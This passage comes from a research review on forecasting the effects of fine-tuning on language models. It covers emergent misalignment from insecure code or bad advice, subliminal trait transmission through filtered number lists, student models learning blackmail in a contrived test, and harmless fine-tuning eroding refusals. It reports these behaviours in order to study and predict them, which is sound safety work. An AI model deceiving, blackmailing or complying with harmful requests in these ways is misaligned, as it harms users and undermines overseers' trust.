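The last column is the basis for the paper's title. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the gap became significant, so Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task and avoided a detectable gap. OpenAI doesn't release checkpoints of GPT-4o, so for that model Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of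 its default. This kept 97.7% of task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping. They tracked a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights and found that the insecure-code and secure-code versions began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps. The versions' performance on the coding task had separated earlier but was still improving, so stopping then would have given up some of that improvement. Both studies found the same order of events, and their conclusions differ mainly on how much a developer loses by stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein's "safe" checkpoints are those where the gap wasn't statistically significant, so a small gap could still be present.

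Changing the data removed most of the benefit of stopping early. When the training examples were reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping early enough to avoid misalignment never preserved 90% of the task learning. Bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm and safety, which may be why it was so hard to separate learning the task from becoming misaligned.

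Schreiber and Goldstein also looked for warning signs in the base models. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code, with a correlation of -0.60 between starting score and change. This is of some use to developers, because the model they release has the whole change, not just the part caused by the code being insecure. But a model with a low starting score has less room to fall, and noise in the starting score also makes the correlation more negative. The starting score had almost no relation to the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (a correlation of -0.15, p = 0.50). It seems to predict how much alignment a model loses from fine-tuning in general, rather than whether the insecure-code dataset will cause emergent misalignment.

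### Why a gradual change can look sudden

Part of the apparent suddenness may come from measuring behaviour as a percentage. A model's probabilities come from internal scores, and it is often more natural to describe a change in terms of log-odds. If a behaviour has probability $p$, its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The same shift in log-odds can leave one behaviour rare and make another the norm, depending on how likely each was before fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning adds 4.6 to the log-odds of two behaviours, which multiplies their odds, $p/(1-p)$, by about 100. One starts at 0.01%, or odds of about 1 to 10,000. Its odds become about 1 to 100, so its probability rises to about 1%. The other starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Its odds become about 11 to 1, so its probability rises to about 92%.

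The same arithmetic applies during training. If every ten training steps multiply the odds of the rare behaviour by ten, its probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%. A tester who samples a few dozen answers at each checkpoint will probably see no examples of the behaviour for the first 20 steps and then an apparent collapse, although the log-odds rose at a constant rate.

Two base models with identical test results could respond very differently to the same training, which makes it hard to forecast from the base model. Behaviours with probabilities of 0.01% and 0.0001% would usually both score 0% in a test of 1,000 answers, but raising the log-odds of each by 4.6 takes the first to about 1% and the second only to about 0.01%. Real fine-tuning doesn't shift every behaviour equally, so this calculation can't replace a forecast.

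### Answer length and the choice of test

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that an unintended difference in the data could change the result. They took 6,000 financial questions with risky answers from an earlier study, used GPT-4o to write a safe answer to each, and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky and safe answers in alternating phases. The risky answers made the model broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. After about 40 safe examples, the misalignment seemed to disappear and not to return, even when they trained the model on the risky answers again.

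The safe answers gave the model lasting protection against misalignment, but they were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths while keeping the content, the lasting protection disappeared and the risky answers could misalign the model again. The original result therefore doesn't show that misalignment is shallow or that a little good data protects against it. Rao and colleagues don't establish why length mattered, but longer answers contain more tokens, so each safe example may have supplied more training.

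Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, so their title goes further than the evidence in suggesting that it may be an illusion. Length explained most of the recovery, not the misalignment itself, and they tested only one model. Still, a forecaster who had recorded the topic, tone and number of examples would have left out length, the property that mattered.

The choice of test can mislead in a similar way. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce a benchmark called EMERGE, which scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. If $r_b$ is a behaviour's rate in the base and $r'_b$ its rate after fine-tuning, the score is

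$$\Delta_b=\frac{r'_b-r_b}{1-r_b}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because the behaviour has covered half the distance to 100%.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the misalignment scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Twelve of the datasets had a harmless counterpart with the same prompts, and training on those barely raised the scores. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did almost 7 percentage points worse on general tests. Qwen's low score may reflect the training method, because LoRA left the part that combines information across tokens unchanged in 48 of the model's 64 layers.

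Every fine-tuned model also answered the original eight questions. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Averaged over the eight base models, models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A short test can therefore show no change even when behaviour it doesn't measure has changed.

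Schreiber and Goldstein found larger effects in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. These results may not conflict, because the largest model in EMERGE had 70 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code only above 200 billion. They acknowledge that their correlation could be due to one or two very large models. Domingues and colleagues used one seed per combination, so some of the differences between their models could be due to chance in training.

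### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, someone reading the training data could see that the code was insecure or the advice was bad. But in subliminal learning, the data look harmless and have no visible connection to the trait the model acquires.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction about animals had no such effect.

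Teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. A GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code produced number lists, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to remove any sign of misalignment, gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

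Whether this happens depends on the base model. Numbers from one kind of model generally had no reliable effect on a student of another kind. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, the two started from the same weights. If the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls, other models would probably pick it up too. Putting the same lists in the student's prompt instead of training on them also had no effect.

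A short calculation explains why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take one small training step that makes it like owls:

$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon\,\Delta_T.$$

For any input $x$, let the matrix $J(x)$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs on $x$ then change by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. The student now takes one training step to imitate those outputs. With squared-error loss, its step is proportional to

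$$\Delta_S=\varepsilon\,E_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\Delta_T.$$

To find out whether the two steps point the same way, multiply them together:

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\varepsilon\,E_x\big\|J(x)\Delta_T\big\|^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The teacher moved in the direction that most quickly improved its score on liking owls. Unless the product is exactly zero, a small enough step by the student improves the same score, whatever inputs the student trained on. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its step then depends mainly on how the two starting models differ and hardly on what the teacher learned about owls.

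Cloud and colleagues prove this more generally, but their theorem covers only a single small step on the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas students in the experiments took many steps on sampled and filtered text. The theorem also gives the direction of the change but not its size, which may be why results were uneven in some open models. Qwen2.5-7B picked up the teacher's preference strongly for a few animals, and weakly or not at all for most. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to a single steering vector, a fixed addition to the model's activations.

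Reading the dataset isn't enough to predict how a fine-tuned model will behave. Two datasets of innocent-looking numbers can affect the same base model differently because different models generated them.

### Switching the teacher

Companies often train new models on answers written by earlier ones, after filtering out answers with unwanted traits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, investigated why such filters work poorly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts and varied which model had written the answers.

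Two of the three traits studied depended mainly on the teacher: refusing to believe that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Both appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely went away with the answers originally used for the open model Olmo 3, which other companies' models had written. The third trait, expressing distress after being told repeatedly that an answer is wrong, depended much less on the teacher.

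The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on just those prompts removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

Underspecification explains this better than the idea that a trait is contained in particular examples. Deleting the date prompts leaves the model with no instruction about dates, so it can adopt any behaviour that fits the thousands of remaining Gemini answers. Replacing them gives it examples of a different behaviour, which determine what it learns, as the extra training example did for the two-weight model. Google DeepMind leaves open whether the model's behaviour after deletion comes from a general Gemini character or from milder forms of the same behaviour in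 the remaining answers.

The researchers see the result as evidence against subliminal learning in the strict sense, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The students showed less date confusion than their teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more blackmail, so they didn't simply copy it. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, where one of the models had refused a request, was enough to increase blackmail.

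### An easier general solution

Why does training on one narrow thing change so much else? One explanation is that "behave badly" is simply easier to learn than "behave badly only when writing code". A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Let training change the log-odds of a harmful answer by

$$s=w_1+w_2c,$$

where $c$ is 1 for coding requests and 0 for everything else. The first weight affects every prompt and the second only affects code. All the training examples are coding requests, so the data determine only the sum $w_1+w_2$. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves both weights equally. If it raises the log-odds by 9.2 on code, it ends at $(4.6, 4.6)$, and the log-odds of harmful answers rise by 4.6 on every other subject as well. A behaviour that had a probability of 0.01% there now has one of about 1%.

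The narrow solution, $(0, 9.2)$, fits the data equally well but is 9.2 from the start, compared with 6.5 for the general solution. Soligo and colleagues developed this explanation for real language models and reported that the general solution reached a lower loss and was more robust to disturbance than the narrow one.

The explanation implies that adding harmless examples on other subjects should help prevent misalignment, since they would hold $w_1$ near zero. Betley and colleagues cite supporting experiments at OpenAI, in which a model trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples became misaligned only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code.

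The timing fits less well. If the general solution came first, misalignment should grow as the model learns the task, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that models mostly learned the task first. The log-odds of misaligned answers could rise while their rate stays near zero, so this result alone doesn't rule out misalignment growing along with the task. But Betley and colleagues also measured the probabilities of misaligned answers, and the secure-code and insecure-code models still diverged later on those probabilities than on the task.

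The base model and the data may not determine the order in which a model learns its training task and becomes less truthful. Schreiber and Goldstein tracked performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole coding task before it became measurably less truthful, but with the other it became less truthful after learning only 6% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B also followed both patterns, one on each seed.

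### A character the model can already play

Ease of learning alone does not easily explain the teaching control, because the code was identical. A second explanation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would give such answers. Pretraining text contains many kinds of characters, and a model trained on it can imitate them. An assistant that slips flaws into code without telling the user is probably malicious, while one that writes flawed code for a security class is being helpful. Training on code with undisclosed flaws would strengthen a malicious character, which would then also shape the model's answers to questions about husbands and boredom.

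Researchers have found some direct evidence for this inside models. Betley and colleagues describe work at OpenAI that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the activations that became stronger with training on insecure code and also appeared on unrelated prompts. Other researchers found directions in the activations that they could add or subtract to raise or lower emergent misalignment. These findings make emergent misalignment much harder to dismiss as an accident of the test questions.

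A single villainous character doesn't explain all the results, though. In EMERGE, models with the same overall rate often had quite different faults. Google DeepMind likewise concluded that a single "Gemini-ness" variable was unlikely, because the three traits it studied responded differently to the same changes. Assuming several characters can fit these results, but it makes the explanation less predictive. To forecast a result, someone would have to know beforehand which character a dataset brings out in a given base model, how strongly, and why one seed might bring it out more than another.

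### Erosion of safety training

A third explanation is that the model learns nothing new, and fine-tuning only wears away its earlier safety training. This clearly happens to refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that complied with almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, some complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests.

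The model seemed to retain the knowledge behind its refusals. When Guo and colleagues decoded the activations layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew towards the output, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and higher. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without retraining. A small change near the output can therefore greatly affect behaviour while leaving most of the model intact.

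Erosion would also explain why the best-aligned models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study lost the most. But it can't be the only cause of emergent misalignment, though it may make the damage worse. Secure and insecure code should both erode safety training, but only insecure code produced the broad effect. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a raw pretrained model, which had no safety training to lose, and insecure code made it misaligned at a high rate while secure code didn't. The model answered everything with code, so they had to embed the questions in a programming task, which makes the exact rates uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model could behave worse than the pretrained model underneath it, which also suggests a cause other than erosion.

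### Overlap with sensitive directions

The last explanation is the geometric one from Springer and colleagues, in which a dataset is dangerous if training on it moves the weights along safety-sensitive directions. They measure this with an Overlap Score. For each weight matrix, they take the change $\Delta W$ made by fine-tuning, write it as one long list, and compress the list to 4,096 numbers with a random projection $P$. The score is

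$$\mathrm{OS}=\big(P\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^{\top}F\,\big(P\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information, estimated from the base model's gradients on 100 safe answers and compressed in the same way. Suppose there are only two directions, and $F$ gives the first a sensitivity of 100 and the second a sensitivity of 1. A change of 0.1 along the first scores $100\times0.1^2=1$, and the same change along the second scores 0.01.

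In full fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues found low scores for mathematics problems and dialogue summaries. Risky financial advice and bad medical advice scored similarly to openly harmful data. However, the score didn't clearly separate the harmless sets from a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. The compression may have added too much noise, or the instructions may have been too varied.

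This explanation is compatible with the other three, since a malicious character or an eroded refusal must correspond to some change in the weights. However, the evidence for it is an incomplete test of emergent misalignment, because Springer and colleagues measured harm by the models' responses to 520 harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment appears mainly on harmless questions. In addition, most experiments on emergent misalignment in open models used LoRA, and with LoRA the score showed no clear relationship with harm.

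Springer and colleagues propose using the score to assess risk before deployment and say it needs only the dataset and $F$. But the formula contains $\Delta W$, which doesn't exist until after fine-tuning. A developer could use the score to flag a fine-tuned model before testing its behaviour, but not to choose between two datasets before training on either.

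## Ways to forecast the result before training

Unlike the Overlap Score, most other forecasting methods use only information that a developer has before training or soon after it starts. The papers that introduced them seldom compare them with simply predicting that the model's behaviour won't change, but readers can often make that comparison from the published numbers.

### Expert judgement

The easiest method is to ask experts. Before publishing their results on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues surveyed experts about what the fine-tuning would do, and the respondents didn't expect the result. Owain Evans, who worked on the experiments, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the team hadn't revealed that they had a surprising result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) adds that the survey was pre-registered,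 meaning the researchers put their plan on record before collecting answers.

In effect, the experts forecast no change on questions unrelated to code. That forecast was wrong for the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code, but would have been right for the two control models trained on code.

One failed forecast is weak evidence about how well experts predict in general. The forecast came from what Evans called a "little survey", and researchers are most likely to run one when a result has already surprised them. Forecasters will look worse on such a result than on a random sample of fine-tuning runs, most of which are probably unsurprising.

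Experts would probably do better today on similar cases. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, on datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset, so it is now easy to guess that such training will cause misalignment, but still hard to guess how much. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 18% to 39% in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, and Gemma models became much less misaligned than Qwen and Llama models. Fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned the coding version of Qwen but not the ordinary chat version.

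### Asking a language model to forecast

A language model can read far more training data than a human expert can. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps it predict the effects of fine-tuning. Each of the paper's about 5,000 questions combines a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will increase the behaviour.

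To find the correct forecasts, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on data from a collection of 32 datasets. They gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions for each behaviour, with one misaligned option per question, and sampled 20 answers to each question. An increase in misaligned answers counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

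The final test used the five most capable models, with datasets that had not been used to build the forecasters. The behaviour increased in about 22% of the 426 test cases, so always forecasting no increase would have been right about 78% of the time.

Seventeen leading language models did little better than guessing when given a description of the case and 100 training examples. Their AUC, the ranking measure Borkar and colleagues used for memorisation, ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. When the models due for fine-tuning made the forecasts themselves, the AUC was 0.448, worse than guessing. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, though, so the poor result may have little to do with self-knowledge.

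Other evidence also suggests that models have little special insight into themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do various things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. The study involved no fine-tuning. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28. The average behaviour of *other* models predicted a model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53. Models that predict their current behaviour this poorly are unlikely to know how training will change it.

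Blandfort and Pawar also tried fine-tuning models on records of the models' own behaviour. Some predictions improved, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it.

### Splitting the forecast into parts

Chen and colleagues got much better forecasts by giving the language model a smaller job. One model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns in it. Another step rates, from the report, how coherently the data push towards a given behaviour. A logistic regression, fitted to the results of earlier fine-tuning runs, then combines four numbers:

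- how often the behaviour increased in those earlier runs
- how coherently the new data push towards it
- the highest such rating for any of the 16 behaviours, which serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the data are
- how often the base model already chooses the misaligned option

If $z_1,\dots,z_4$ are these numbers on a common scale, the forecast probability $p$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1z_1+b_2z_2+b_3z_3+b_4z_4,$$

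where the fitting determines the coefficients $b_j$.

The table below compares this system with others. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an increase and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. The scores for the two constant forecasts follow from the 22% rate of increases.

| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
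| No increase (always 0%) | 0.5 | about 0.22 |
| Always 22% | 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| Inkling, an open model, prompted directly | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| The four numbers with logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The full system clearly beat both constant forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well using the same four numbers, but its probabilities were so far off that always answering 22% would have scored better.

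The system is less impressive as a yes-or-no test. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set that the researchers rebalanced so that half the cases had an increase. In 100 ordinary cases, 22 have an increase. If the system is right 70% of the time both on cases with an increase and on cases without one, it would catch about 15 of those 22 and raise about 23 false alarms. It would be right in about 70 cases overall, while always forecasting no increase would be right in 78 but miss every increase. A developer who can investigate a false alarm with little effort should still prefer the system.

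At least on this benchmark, the base model's own behaviour added very little to the forecast, and the training data were much more useful. Used alone, the base model's rate of misaligned answers had an AUC of 0.410, worse than guessing. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or behaviour, and the regression relied almost entirely on how broadly harmful the data were.

The evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in conversation. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a set of ordinary chats. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but simulated conversations with one of these models showed no clear benefit.

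### Putting the training data in the prompt

A developer can also put some training examples in the base model's prompt and then ask it test questions. Models often pick up a pattern from such examples without any change to their weights. If the examples make the answers worse, fine-tuning on them might do the same.

Putting the training examples in the prompt works best as a forecast when the test question resembles those examples. It predicts out-of-distribution effects poorly, and those are usually the ones a developer needs to know about. Insecure code in the prompt doesn't produce the broad misalignment that training on it can, and number lists in the prompt didn't pass on a love of owls as training on them did. In both cases, this method would have wrongly predicted no change. Research on subliminal learning suggests that the trait is passed on through the effect of training steps on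 the weights, which a prompt doesn't change.

In 2026, researchers tried to fix this by training a model to imitate its own fine-tuned versions. They used 100 areas of advice, such as careers and finance, each with its own slightly harmful answers. The procedure had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on answers from one area, such as careers.
2. Ask the copy a question from another area, such as how much to invest, and record its answer.
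3. Show the original model some of the careers examples, ask it the investment question, and train it to give the copy's answer.

This training used 2,500 pairs drawn from fifty of the areas. The researchers tested the result on pairs with at least one new area, and had another model score the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

With a Qwen model of 4 billion weights, the trained model's scores were closer to those of the real fine-tuned copies than any alternative method's were. One alternative was to reuse answers from copies fine-tuned on other areas, much as a developer might fine-tune once and assume that every similar dataset would have the same effect. With a model of 0.5 billion weights, reusing answers worked better than the trained model. The choice of training area hardly affected how these smaller copies answered, so the trained model had almost no differences to predict.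 Its scores were also badly calibrated.

The comparison didn't include the no-change forecast, which would probably have done badly, since training on harmful advice in one area tends to make a model's advice in other areas harmful too. But a person who had seen a few examples could have guessed that pattern.

The researchers therefore moved on to trivial preferences. For example, training a model to say that it dreamed of being an artist made it more likely to say that it handled stress with creative activities. The method did well here with a 14-billion-weight model, though this link isn't very surprising either. They then looked for generalisation that a person couldn't have guessed, but failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion weights. The method therefore remains untested on the kind of case that the experts failed to predict.

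### Adding the data to the base model's activations

*From Data to Behavior* introduces a method that changes the base model's activations instead of its prompt. The software runs the base on each of $n$ training examples and records the activations at the last token. At layer $\ell$, their average is

$$\bar h_\ell=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_{\ell,i}.$$

While the base answers test questions, the software adds a multiple of this average to the activations at every layer:

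$$\tilde a_\ell=a_\ell+s\,\bar h_\ell.$$

The coefficient $s$ scales the added vector. The forecast is how often the altered model shows the behaviour. This is the same operation as steering, except that the vector comes from the whole dataset and nobody has to specify beforehand what to look for.

The researchers tested the method on the kind of data that produces subliminal learning. They told models to love pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the UK, collected their answers on other subjects, and filtered out visible traces of the preference. A keyword search found nothing in the data, and neither did GPT-4o, even when its prompt explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. They also tested it on harmless instructions and the secure and insecure code from the work on emergent misalignment, and measured how often the model complied with 200 attack prompts.

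These are the results for Qwen3-14B. The rate in the base model is also the no-change forecast.

| Behaviour and fine-tuning data | Base rate | Method's forecast | Rate after fine-tuning | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the panda as favourite animal | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | Method |
| Names the UK as favourite place | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | Method |
| Names Reagan as favourite leader | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | Method |
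| Names New York as favourite place | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | No change |
| Unsafe answers, instructions on safety topics | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% | No change |
| Unsafe answers, instructions on other topics | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% | No change |
| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% | Method |
| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% | Method |

The method came closer than a prediction of no change in five of the eight cases. Its average error was 22 percentage points, compared with 25 for no change, but New York and Reagan account for most of both figures. Without those two, the averages are 3.7 and 6.6. The method seems to detect a real signal in data where a careful reader would find nothing.

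The method also made large errors. It got the direction right for Reagan but predicted only about a seventh of the rise. For New York, it forecast a rise, but the rate fell sharply. The hidden preference may not have caused the drop, because fine-tuning on neutral data also cut the rate, from 75.8% to 0.8%. The method had forecast no notable change from the neutral data.

### How the researchers chose the scaling coefficient

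The forecast depends heavily on $s$, and the right value differs between models and tasks. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and write in the main text that they selected "the best result as our prediction". If "best" meant closest to the true outcome, the forecast would depend on the outcome it was supposed to predict.

The paper's appendix gives a more defensible rule: use the largest coefficient that keeps the text coherent while bringing out as much of the behaviour as possible. The detailed results fit this rule better. For the instructions on safety topics, a coefficient of 1 gave 43.25%, close to the true 41.85%, but the researchers reported the 47.25% from a coefficient of 2. With a coefficient of 3, the text became incoherent and the rate fell to 0.5%.

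A rule that picks the strongest expression of a behaviour pushes forecasts upwards. At $s=0$ the model is the base model, so the highest rate over all the coefficients can't be lower than the base rate, and all eight forecasts in the table are above it. A developer using this rule would never forecast a fall like New York's, however strong the evidence for one.

Some of the predicted rise may also come from disturbing the model rather than from anything in the data. For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting twice the average gave an unsafe rate of 48.00%, slightly more than adding it did. But for the instructions on other topics, adding twice the average gave 52.10% and subtracting it gave 40.35%, while adding random vectors lowered the rate to 35.68%.

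The method also needs access to the model's activations, so nobody outside the developer can use it on a closed model. It saves computing time, but perhaps not enough to matter for small jobs. The panda forecast took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, while the LoRA run it was meant to replace took 2,519 seconds (42 minutes), which is short enough that many developers would rather do the run.

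### Measuring the data along a trait direction

*Persona Vectors* (2025) uses a direction that researchers choose in advance. To find a direction $v$ for sycophancy, they average a model's activations on sycophantic answers and subtract the average on answers without the trait. They then compare each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $\hat y_i$ that the base model would have given to the same prompt $x_i$:

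$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat y_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If the training answers average 3 along the sycophancy direction and the base model's own answers average 1, then $\Delta=2$. Subtracting the base model's average makes sense because a model has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway.

The trait is forecast to grow if $\Delta$ is positive and to shrink if it is negative. Because $\Delta$ is measured in units of activation, a developer needs the outcomes of earlier runs, ideally from the same base model, to convert it into percentage points. Even if the correlation across datasets were high, the forecast for any one dataset could still be far off. The method also covers only traits for which somebody has thought to build a direction, so it could miss something like emergent misalignment, which experts didn't predict.

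### Short trial runs

A developer can also start the fine-tuning, stop early and forecast the rest. The risk decomposition by Luo and colleagues is an attempt to work out how much this can help. Let $R$ be the final score and $I_c$ everything that a forecaster knows after $c$ training steps, including facts about the base and the data. The best possible forecast then has an expected squared error of

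$$L(c)=\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{intrinsic limit}}+\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid I_c)-\mathrm{Var}(R\mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{optimisation variance}}.$$

The intrinsic limit is the uncertainty that would remain even after watching the whole of training. The optimisation variance is the part that more training steps would resolve. Luo and colleagues derive a limit on how quickly it can shrink. For large $c$, it is at least about

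$$K\,c^{-\alpha},$$

where $K$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that depend on the task and the training method. If $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and the variance falls as fast as this allows, halving it takes four times as many steps.

The limit comes from the randomness of training. Each step uses only a few examples, so it pushes the weights in a partly random direction, and a forecaster can't know the pushes still to come. Suppose that the learning rate at step $t$ is proportional to $t^{-\rho}$, with $\rho$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1. The combined variance of all the pushes after step $c$ is then roughly proportional to

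$$\sum_{t=c}^{\infty}t^{-2\rho}\ \propto\ c^{-(2\rho-1)},$$

which gives $\alpha=2\rho-1$. The derivation assumes that the weights are already near a stable solution and that the score changes smoothly with them. It also assumes endless training, whereas real fine-tuning ends after a fixed number of steps. Luo and colleagues present the result as a limit for one phase of training, not as a law for the whole of it.

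Because each extra step teaches the forecaster less than the one before, there is a point at which stopping makes sense. If a step costs as much as $q$ units of squared error, the best length for a trial is the $c$ that minimises $Kc^{-\alpha}+qc$, which is

$$c^*=\left(\frac{\alpha K}{q}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $K=100$, $\alpha=1$ and $q=0.01$, the best length is 100 steps.

Luo and colleagues describe three regimes, or types of task:

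- **Static-sufficient:** the base and the data nearly settle the score, so a trial run adds little. Judging whether a film review is positive is an example.
- **Dynamic-critical:** the score is predictable, but only from a longer trial. School mathematics problems are an example.
- **Noise-dominant:** the intrinsic limit is large, so even a long trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. This can happen when many of the labels are wrong.

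To test the theory, they fine-tuned five models of up to 8 billion weights with LoRA on public datasets, using 1,500 runs with different seeds for each task and trial length. The spread between runs fell roughly as a power of the trial length. Trials of 25 steps assigned 69% of tasks to the same regime as the full analysis, and trials of 100 steps raised this to 90%. Trials of 200 steps took 71% more compute than trials of 100 steps and didn't increase the agreement.

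These experiments are unusually large, but they support the theory less strongly than their size suggests. Before fitting the curve, the researchers smoothed the measured spread so that it could never rise with trial length, and they usually left out the first one or two points. These steps partly built in a steady decline. The researchers also assigned tasks to regimes using the same fitted numbers that define the regimes, so the clear separation on their chart isn't independent evidence.

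The meaning of the intrinsic limit is also unclear. Anyone who had observed a full training run would have the finished weights, so the only remaining uncertainty would be noise in the scoring. Luo and colleagues attribute the limit partly to a mismatch between the model and the data, but the finished weights would already reflect that mismatch.

One study compared forecasts based on facts about the base model and training data, on early training, and on both together. Information from early training helped mainly on dynamic-critical tasks. The comparison didn't include the no-change forecast, and the scores measured task performance, not unintended behaviour.

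Trial runs can miss unintended behaviour because it may appear late in training. In the experiments by Schreiber and Goldstein, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment became detectable, so a forecast based on a trial that stopped halfway would usually have wrongly predicted no change. However, if the developer goes on to finish the same run, the trial has already shown some of the effect of the run's random seed, which methods that use only the base model and the data cannot do.

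### Predicting the effect of removing examples

Much more accurate forecasts are possible for a narrower question: once a run is complete, how would the same model have turned out if certain examples had been missing? Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each of the $n$ training examples a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is left out. Let $f(w)$ be the finished model's loss on some test question. For small changes in the weights,

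$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i},$$

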